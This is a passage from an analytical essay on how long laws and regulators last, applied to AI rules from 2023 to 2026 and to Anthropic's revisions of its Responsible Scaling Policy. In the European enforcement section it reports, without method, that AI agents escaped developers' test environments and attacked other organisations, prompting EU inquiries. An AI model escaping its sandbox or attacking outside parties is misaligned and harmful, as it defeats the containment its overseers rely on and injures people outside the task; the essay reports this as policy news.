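Leaving the United States would be even harder. A frontier developer needs enormous data centres, most of which are there, and advanced chips, whose export the US government controls. It can build data centres abroad, as OpenAI is doing in Abu Dhabi, but only with chips that the government allows to be exported. The government can also restrict the models themselves. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny foreigners access to its two most capable models, which Graylin and Rosenwasser describe as the first American export control on an AI model. Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities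 in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government could probably use the same power to stop a developer from taking its best models abroad.

Moving between American states is much easier, and so is building the next data centre in another country. Legislators also can't easily tell a bluff from a real plan to leave, so they may weaken a rule in response to a threat even if the company would have stayed.

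## How long do laws and regulatory regimes last?

Whether a government weakens a particular rule often depends on local politics, so a few cases can't show how long rules usually last. Political scientists have tried to find out by following hundreds of constitutions, agencies and laws from the year they began, using methods borrowed from medical studies of how long patients live after a treatment.

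### How to measure a lifetime

The **hazard rate** is the chance that a law or agency still alive at the start of a year ends during it. If the hazard is the same number h every year, the share still in force after t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

A survival curve plots S(t), the share of laws still in force after t years. With a constant hazard of 3% a year, 97% of laws remain after one year, 74% after ten and 40% after thirty. The half-life, the time it takes for half of them to end, is ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.97, or about 23 years.

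Many laws are still in force when the data end, so nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call such cases censored. Suppose a researcher follows ten laws, and one ends in its first year. Three others are only a year old when the data end. Of the remaining six, one ends in its second year. Counting the three young laws as two-year survivors would put two-year survival at 80%, and leaving them out would put it at 71%. The standard method counts each law for as long as the researcher observed it. Nine out of ten laws lasted the first year and five out of six lasted the second, so estimated two-year survival is 0.9 × 5/6, or 75%.

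A badly chosen sample can mislead even more. In 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared American agencies in 1923 and 1973 and found that about 15% of the 1923 agencies had ended, which implies a hazard of about 0.3% a year. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) points out that this comparison misses every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the big executive departments, which may be less likely to end than independent ones.

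### Constitutions, agencies and programmes

Lewis followed 426 American agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended (59%, though his paper prints 62%). The data cover 6,550 agency-years, so an average of about 3.8% of agencies ended each year, more than ten times the rate Kaufman's comparison implies. At that rate, fewer than a third of agencies would last thirty years.

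An agency's rules often survive the agency, so abolishing a new AI regulator would not necessarily end its rules. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining work to a new board in the Department of Transportation.

National constitutions have a similar record. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, found that only half last longer than 19 years. If the risk were constant, a constitution would have about a 3.6% chance of ending each year. Thomas Jefferson had proposed that constitutions expire after 19 years, because he thought the dead should not rule the living. An early stage of the book's research covered some 760 constitutions and found an average age of 16 years, according to the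 Illinois News Bureau.

*Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions have reached the age of 100. That figure overstates their fragility, because many countries became independent after 1945 and their constitutions can't be 100 years old yet. Social and political crises also threaten constitutions, so their record is a poor guide to how long ordinary regulation lasts in a stable democracy.

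Government programmes change even more often. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, traced every domestic programme the US government set up between 1971 and 2003, and recorded separately whether Congress ended it or restructured it. Both were common, and budgets also changed a good deal. Eric Patashnik, a political scientist, told the Niskanen Center that, according to their study, a programme has a 4 to 5% chance of ending or changing form in each of its first ten years. That amounts to a 34 to 40% chance over the decade.

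### Major laws and close votes

Congress rarely repeals an entire major law, but it often repeals parts of one. The political scientist Jordan Ragusa tracked landmark American laws passed between 1951 and 2006 and counted a repeal whenever Congress struck out at least one provision. In LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he reports that the risk of such a repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes and then falls steadily.

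This way of counting makes long laws look fragile. If each provision independently has a 0.1% chance of repeal in a given year, a law with ten provisions has a 1% chance of losing at least one that year. A law with 1,300 provisions, Ragusa's rough guess for the 2010 health care reform, has a 73% chance. Congress repealed one of that law's provisions, a tax-reporting duty for businesses, within about a year, but the law as a whole is still in force.

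To estimate how much difference passing a policy makes decades later, Freitas-Groff's *How long do policy changes matter?* uses more than 800 policies that American states had put to referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A proposal that gets 50.5% of the vote is about as popular as one that gets 49.5%, so narrow winners and narrow losers should differ mainly in whether they passed. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in place. Just under 40% of the narrow losers were also in place, and most of those had passed in the first few decades after the original vote. About half of the surviving policies would therefore probably have been in place even if they had lost the original vote.

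Converting these results into constant hazards makes them easier to compare, although real hazards change with age:

| Source | What researchers followed | Yearly hazard | Share left after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkins and colleagues | National constitutions | 3.6% | 69% |
| Lewis | US agencies created 1946–1997 | 3.8% | 68% |
| Berry and colleagues | US programmes in their first decade, counting restructuring as an end | 4–5% | 60–66% |
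| Freitas-Groff | State policies that narrowly won a referendum | about 0.2% | 98% |

The last row differs so much partly because Freitas-Groff and Lewis define survival differently. Freitas-Groff counts a policy as in place if any version of it is in force, even if the state repealed it and later restored it. Lewis can count an agency as ended even when its staff are doing similar work under another name. So policies seem to last much longer than the organisations that carry them out. This is only partly reassuring, because a regulatory regime needs an agency and a budget as well as a rule.

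### The cycle in finance

American finance was tightly regulated for about 45 years in the twentieth century. *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012), by the economists Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef, measures this with an index of financial deregulation from 1909 to 2006. The index combines limits on bank branches, the separation of commercial from investment banking, caps on interest rates, and the separation of banking from insurance. These rules were loose until the 1930s and tight until about 1980, then were loosened in steps until the end of the century.

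An index of this kind can capture gradual loosening, whereas a survival study would count the Glass-Steagall Act as surviving until Congress repealed parts of it in 1999, long after the Federal Reserve's rulings had removed much of its effect.

Pay in finance followed the index closely. Finance workers earned far more than workers in other industries around 1930, similar amounts in the middle of the century, and far more again by 2006, when they earned about 50% more than people with similar education elsewhere. Philippon and Reshef think deregulation let firms do more complicated work and hire more skilled people to do it. If so, each round of deregulation may also have left the industry with more money to lobby for the next. But the industry's growth could also have caused the deregulation, and one cycle in one country isn't enough evidence to tell which came first.

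*Regulatory Cycles* (2018), by International Monetary Fund economist Jihad Dagher, compares ten famous financial booms and crashes since the 18th century. Governments tended to loosen rules and supervision during the boom and tighten them after the crash, and some of the new rules didn't survive the next boom. Dagher chose cases that ended in a crash, so they can't show how often governments loosened rules during a boom and no crash followed.

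Events since 2008 fit his pattern. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, which automatically put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018, after several years of growth, it raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. The stricter rules might not have saved it, since it had made an ordinary bad bet on interest rates and supervisors had noticed problems without forcing the bank to fix them. Still, Congress loosened the law within eight years, much sooner than the main loosening of the 1930s rules.

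If AI goes through the same cycle, governments will be most lenient during the investment boom, when developers are taking the most risks, and will tighten the rules only after a disaster. This works tolerably well in finance because economies recover from crashes, but it would be too late if the harm from AI were irreversible.

### Who passed it and who holds power now

The political conditions under which a law passes seem to affect how long it lasts. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) argue in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate when a major law passes influence whether Congress later changes it. Ragusa found that laws passed under divided government are more durable, though the difference appears only over a long enough period. That makes sense if both parties had to agree to the law and neither came to power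 promising to undo it.

A later change of majority has a larger and better documented effect. In Lewis's data, an agency's hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. The hazard was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. It more than tripled when an agency created under one party's full control came under the other's. Berry and colleagues found the same tendency for programmes.

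Ragusa and Birkhead catalogued major repeals by Congress from 1877 to 2012. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), repeals are most likely when the majority party is united and has just regained power after a long time in opposition. The Republicans who took over Congress in 1995 met both conditions, and within five years they repealed the national speed limit, the main cash welfare programme and parts of Glass-Steagall.

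The evidence from Britain on whether political turnover shortens the lives of public bodies is mixed. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to abolish agencies their predecessors had created. O'Leary (2015) examined the cull of public bodies that a new British government announced in 2010 and found no significant effect of political turnover. Advisory bodies were about five times as likely as other types to be included in the cull. A single cull is weaker evidence than 23 years of decisions, and a government in a hurry to save money may pick the bodies that are easiest to close.

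How long a rule lasts also depends on its legal form. Lewis found that agencies created by Congress were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, presumably because a president can undo an executive action alone. Agency regulations are especially easy to cancel soon after they are issued. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a recent regulation by a simple majority, and the agency may not issue a similar one unless a new law authorizes it. Brookings' *What will deregulation look like under the second Trump administration?* explains that a new Congress can also cancel regulations issued in the last months of the previous Congress. Congress had used this power only once before 2017, but it then cancelled 16 of the Obama administration's regulations, according to NOTUS's *How Far Will Republicans Push the Law to Undo Biden’s Agenda?*.

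The risk of repeal or closure can peak years after a law or agency is created. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) explains this with a model in which politicians learn slowly whether an agency works. Closing it is costly and hard to reverse, so they wait for evidence of failure before they act. Ragusa's ten-year peak fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that the losing party often needs about a decade to win full control.

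### Detail, flexibility and people who depend on the rule

Constitutions last longer when they are detailed, easy to amend and drafted with many groups taking part. Detail could help by making violations easier to recognise, which Weingast's model of citizens and rulers requires. Groups that fought for particular clauses also have a reason to defend them.

Norway's constitution dates from 1814, and Ginsburg and Melton attribute its survival to how easy it is to amend. The American constitution is even older and very hard to amend, so flexibility in the text can't be essential. American judges have supplied some flexibility by reinterpreting old clauses. Countries that amend their constitutions instead of replacing them may also be more stable to begin with. For AI law, flexibility has a drawback, since a clause that lets officials update a threshold also lets them raise it until the law covers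 nobody.

Political scientists often argue that a law becomes safe from repeal once enough people depend on it. Ragusa's reason, in *Undoing Past Policies*, is that the few people who would lose a lot from repeal fight harder than the many who would gain a little, much as in Stigler's account of lobbying. The 2012 article *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies* compares four cases. Congress abolished three of the agencies, while the National Endowment for the Arts survived with the help of an active network of supporters.

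Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) examines reforms that benefit the general public at the expense of organised interests, which are the hardest kind to protect. Airline deregulation lasted after Congress closed the agency that had set fares and airlines spent heavily on route networks that made sense only in a free market. The tax reform of 1986, which closed loopholes and lowered rates, did much worse, because the groups that wanted loopholes remained and Congress could still grant them. A 1996 law to phase out farm subsidies also failed once crop prices fell and farmers asked for help. Patashnik concludes that a reform lasts if it breaks up the old interests and leads people to invest in the new arrangement.

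Freitas-Groff's results don't support this as a general rule, since he found no evidence that policies create their own support. His data best fit the explanation that people stop thinking about an issue after the vote, so neither side bothers to reopen it. Policies that received more news coverage or directly affected more people persisted less. His sample is much larger than Patashnik's and comes closer to an experiment, but it consists mostly of state policies that few people would spend millions to defend or attack. Dependent groups may matter more in the rare cases where someone seriously tries to repeal a law.

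Even rich beneficiaries can't always save a law. Before the 2025 Congress met, Ragusa thought both the law that subsidises American chip factories and the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidises clean energy, had a good chance of surviving. Companies stood to lose billions, and 18 House Republicans had asked their leader not to rush to repeal the energy tax credits. In July 2025, Congress ended or phased out many of those credits anyway, less than three years after creating them, but made the tax credit for chip factories more generous. Both laws had rich beneficiaries, but only the chip law also had a strong national security argument that appealed to the majority in Congress.

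AI rules share some features with the short-lived cases. They are new, they attract a lot of attention, and some of the world's richest companies have reasons to reopen them. The people who benefit will never know which accident a rule prevented, so they are unlikely to form a lobby.

### A rule can last without working

A rule can last a long time without working well. James and colleagues found that British agencies that met their performance targets were no less likely to be abolished than those that missed them, and that the replacements performed no better. Ragusa likewise found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective. An effective AI regulator could therefore be abolished after a change of government, and an ineffective one could last for decades.

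Treaties show most clearly that a rule can last without working, because countries seldom cancel them. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 224 studies and found that treaties on trade and finance generally worked, but those on subjects such as human rights and the environment mostly didn't. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms seemed to make treaties more effective. Averages across such different treaties can hide individual successes, and the countries that accept enforcement may be the ones that already intended to comply. Still, the finding suggests that an AI treaty is less likely to work if it relies only on promises and reports.

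None of these samples covers a technology that changes as fast as AI. That may not matter much for predicting repeal, since elections happen every few years however quickly AI improves. But drift depends on the pace of technology. A law with a 3% chance of repeal each year has an 86% chance of still being on the books after five years, but by then a fixed computing threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act could miss many of the abilities it was meant to cover. Freitas-Groff suspects that even ordinary policies now last so long that obsolescence may limit their effects more than repeal does.

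## Have governments' AI rules grown weaker or stronger since 2023?

At the start of 2023, hardly any laws dealt specifically with the most capable AI models. By December 2026, the European Union, China and several American states had such laws. But governments also revoked, postponed or cut some of their AI rules in that time, in a few cases before anyone had to obey them.

### What the EU postponed and what it added

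The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its first bans began in February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The largest part covers "high-risk" systems, such as programs that choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Most of those rules were due to apply from August 2026.

The EU postponed it less than a month before it was due to start. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July that amends the Act, moved the start to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, it moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards were late and some countries had not set up enforcement authorities, so complying would have cost companies much more than planned.

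The delay has some permanent effects, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on sale when its rules take effect. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without meeting the new rules, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. The Omnibus gives companies 16 more months to release exempt systems. Most software changes often, which limits the exemption, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

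The Omnibus delayed some rules, softened others and added new bans. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website, lists 11 changes. Three are delays, including four extra months for older systems to start marking the text and images they generate. Three others narrow or soften a rule. For instance, companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Two changes ban AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. One gives more power to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the other two are mostly technical.

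The new power covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The AI Office can now inspect such a company and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with an order. For a developer with yearly turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is about $6.8 million a day. At that rate, the payments would exceed the Act's usual maximum fine of 3% of yearly turnover after 219 days.

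In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got most of what they wanted on high-risk systems and nothing on general-purpose models. This is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because the standards really were late. However, industry experts help write those standards.

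### Four months of European enforcement

Developers of general-purpose models had duties under the EU AI Act for a year before anyone could punish them for a breach. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

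In October, the European Commission began asking OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from the companies' tests over the summer and attacked other organisations. It isn't clear that the EU's AI Act covers such cases. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that it applies once a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. If courts accept this reading, officials will have strengthened the Act by extending it to a new danger without changing its text.

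The Commission sent more specific questions on 6 November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. So far, the Commission has officially only sent questions and has not fined any developer of general-purpose models under the Act.

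The ban on sexual deepfakes came into force on 2 December. On the same day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about apps that digitally undress people, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports that nine of the ten most popular websites of this kind were still accessible in the EU that day. One day is too short to judge a ban, but the article also reports a more lasting problem. More than a year after the deadline, 14 of the EU's 27 members had no permanent regulator for the Act. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed one, and the other 11 had only temporary ones.

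The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Washington revokes a rule and tries to stop the states

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that made developers tell the government about their largest models, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. Based on Lewis's study of agencies, one would expect rules made by one president alone and inherited by a president of the other party to fail first.

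The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration founded to test models, has changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects Congress to ask how the center's mission has changed and whether staff changes have reduced its capacity and independence.

The federal government has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the order's effect depends mostly on how judges rule and whether states give in to the threat of a lawsuit.

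In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would override much of state AI law. This is called preemption, which means a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules on a subject.

The administration has preferred voluntary arrangements with developers. In June 2026 it ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework with frontier developers. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. Yet in June the administration had also used export law to make Anthropic withhold its two most capable models from foreigners. American developers therefore have fewer standing federal duties than in late 2023, but they can face sudden orders that they could not have predicted from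 published rules.

### State laws that shrank and spread

Colorado passed the first broad American AI law in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026. Shortly before it was due to take effect, they replaced it with a narrower law that mainly requires companies to inform people about such decisions.

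In 2024, California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and be able to shut their models down. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Under SB 53, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The largest of these developers must also publish how they handle catastrophic risks.

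New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments of March 2026 removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But the law requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. It takes effect in January 2027.

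Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which adds independent audits. Two California bills from 2025 also deal with who should check developers' claims. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Under an early version of SB 813, certification would also have helped developers defend against lawsuits.

The penalties in these state laws are tiny for a frontier developer. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in yearly sales takes in about every ten minutes. The EU's maximum fine would equal about 11 days of that company's sales. The state laws will therefore work mainly through the information they make public and the embarrassment of being caught breaking them.

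### China, Britain and Canada

China has mostly added rules. It regulated public generative AI services in 2023, required labels on AI-generated content from September 2025, and regulated chatbots that imitate human companions from July 2026. These rules give the government more control over companies without giving citizens any more power to change the rules.

Britain has had few AI rules to weaken. Its government promised in 2024 to legislate on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill to do so by autumn 2026. Its AI Security Institute tests models with the developers' agreement. Canada's main AI bill lapsed, and the minister who then took over AI policy in 2025 said he would put less emphasis on regulation.

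### What the industry's money bought

AI companies spend more on politics than they used to. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on US federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, puts the whole technology industry's lobbying spending in Brussels at about €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023.

The American elections of November 2026 attracted far more. Most of the money from AI groups went through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light national rules in place of state ones. It spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules and has money from Anthropic, spent more than $63 million.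 These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which also reports how their candidates did:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected to Congress | 41 (two races undecided at the time) | 10 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate, 85% against 59%, is weak evidence of its influence because many of the candidates it backed had safe seats. Sledge (2026) tracked the spending in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the results. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

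Both groups spent the most on a Democratic primary in New York in June, more than $20 million combined. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost that primary. In November, Leading the Future's network and a closely linked group put more than $4 million into the Senate campaign of Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that she lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's law, won seats in the House.

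A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might still avoid writing the next AI bill, and the results would not show that influence. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks intimidation was the purpose, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But the industry was divided, and AI money funded both sides of the argument, much as securities firms once opposed the banks over the Glass-Steagall Act.

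In June 2026, news reports described AI companies that had opposed rules and now wanted them. A company could make this switch without changing its view of regulation, because once several states have their own laws, it may prefer a mild national law that overrides them to no national law. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* notes that the two camps disagree most about whether a national law should override state laws.

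### What the elections changed

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, but this figure combines two issues, and many people who dislike data centres are worried about their electricity bills. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but these measures don't regulate AI models.

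Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the national one. Other bills in preparation would make developers liable for harm their systems cause, or tighten controls on AI chip exports.

Passing them will be hard. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Writing for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes these obstacles in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* because they should push Congress towards lighter rules that the president would sign. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* says it is quite possible that many proposals will not pass before the 2028 elections.

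The elections have probably already protected the state laws, because few Democrats want Congress to override them with something weaker, and the checks that make it difficult to pass new laws also make preemption difficult. But as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) points out, the election did not rescind the executive order against state laws. Congress will also be able to hold hearings and demand documents without the president's consent. Before taking control, Democratic committee leaders asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

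### Erosion, cycle or accumulation?

These events give some support to predictions that rules will steadily erode, that they will repeatedly weaken and then return after incidents, and that they will slowly accumulate. The table lists the main changes to binding rules for AI companies. It leaves out voluntary accords, orders that only instruct officials, and duties that began on their original date.

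| Date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China: rules on public generative AI services | New |
| October 2023 | US: order to report on the largest models | New |
| May 2024 | Colorado: law against AI discrimination | New |
| August 2024 | EU: AI Act | New |
| January 2025 | US: 2023 order revoked | Repealed |
| August 2025 | Colorado: start moved to June 2026 | Delayed |
| September 2025 | China: labels on AI content | New |
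| September 2025 | California: SB 53 | New |
| December 2025 | New York: RAISE Act | New |
| March 2026 | New York: release ban removed, fines cut | Narrowed |
| May 2026 | Colorado: law replaced | Narrowed |
| Mid-2026 | Illinois: SB 315 | New |
| July 2026 | EU: high-risk rules postponed | Delayed |
| July 2026 | EU: staff training and other duties softened | Narrowed |
| July 2026 | EU: AI Office gains powers over AI systems | Strengthened |
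| July 2026 | China: rules on humanlike chatbots | New |
| December 2026 | EU: bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | New |

Eleven of these changes add or strengthen rules and six weaken them. These totals matter less than the trend because they count a whole law and a small amendment equally. All four changes in 2023 and 2024 added or strengthened rules. In 2025, three changes did so and two weakened rules, and in 2026 there were four of each.

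The rules were also weakened quickly. By December 2026 the new rules had existed for about 11 years in total, counting each from its adoption until it was first weakened, or until that month if it wasn't. Four were weakened, which implies that a rule had about a 35% chance of being weakened each year. The estimate is about 25% without New York, where the governor had agreed to the cuts when she signed. Both are far above the 4 to 5% a year for young American government programmes, although that figure doesn't count mere delays. With so few rules, one more or one fewer would change the estimate a lot, but the results so far support people who expect erosion.

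The AI rules that legislators postponed or gutted after passing them, in Colorado and the EU, mostly cover everyday uses such as hiring and lending. They apply to thousands of ordinary businesses, which complained about the cost. Apart from Biden's order, rules for frontier developers, which are among the richest companies in the world, have mostly stayed in force once they took effect, partly because the rules require little of them. The developers and their allies won their largest concessions before the rules applied, through the veto of SB 1047 and the cuts to the RAISE Act.

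The idea of a cycle explains the deepfake ban well. The chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people on the platform X, and the Commission opened an investigation in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The ban was in force before the end of the year. The victims were easy to identify, and almost nobody defended the product. The agents' attacks in the summer have so far led to questions, promised hearings and a voluntary accord, but no new binding rule in Europe or the United States. California and New York passed their laws before those attacks, so incidents of that kind can't explain them.

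Slow accumulation best describes the American state laws. A strict proposal failed in California, a milder one passed there, New York added faster reporting, and Illinois added audits. Frontier developers have more legal duties in December 2026 than they had at the start of 2023, but fewer than legislators have voted for since then. Their models have improved far faster than the rules have grown. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it has increased more than a thousandfold since the start of 2023, so rules can accumulate and still cover a shrinking share of the danger.

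Many of these changes are too recent to judge. Eight of the 17 date from 2026. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for four months, and nobody knows whether it will fine a large American company while Trump accuses the EU of targeting American firms. The new laws in New York and Colorado take effect in January 2027. The EU's high-risk rules will not apply before December 2027, and the EU could postpone them again.

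## Have AI companies kept the rules they set themselves?

American laws still require little of frontier developers, so many of the limits on these companies are ones they set themselves. A company can adopt such a rule in a day, without waiting for a legislature, and drop it just as quickly. Several developers publish their safety policies, and Anthropic keeps every old version online, so anyone can compare its past and current promises.

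### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind, the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The company sorted models into levels by how much they could help cause a catastrophe, and listed precautions for each level. It said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it became able to build a model before the precautions were ready. In a footnote, it said that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, described the pledge to pause or delay as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

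Anthropic's pledge not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards always had an exception. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to reach a dangerous ability without equivalent precautions. Many people still took the pledge to be binding, and Anthropic didn't correct them. As late as May 2025, the opening of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) referred to "a public commitment not to train or deploy" such models without adequate safeguards.

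That commitment ended in February 2026 with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company now lists precautions that it thinks the whole industry should take, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong precautions and Anthropic's are weaker.

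The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model reasons this way, because it can take precautions without losing the race only while it is well ahead. But Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because it expected the pledge to become too great a disadvantage.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later came to support it. They had never expected Anthropic to stop for long while its rivals continued, and they think an honest weak promise is better than a strong one that a company won't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because admitting it would trigger expensive precautions or a pause. In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months, which also covers some models it uses only internally.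 However, Anthropic sets those goals, grades its own progress and decides what to leave out of the reports. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

The argument about rivals doesn't explain all of the changes. Anthropic revised the policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and five of those revisions came in 2026. These are some of the main changes, according to the logs that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website and in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*:

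| Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Moved its regular tests from every three months to every six, after finishing one round three days late |
| March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models at the level below |
| May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insiders from the thieves it promised to guard against |
| February 2026 | Dropped the pause pledge, and added risk reports and public safety goals |
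| April 2026 | Let its outside trustees request an independent review of a risk report |
| July 2026 | Promised unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of to all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic made the changes of March and May 2025 shortly before they would have mattered. On 22 May, eight days after narrowing the rule on insiders, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the third level of precautions. But it put these costly precautions in place without being certain that the model needed them, and it has promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do.

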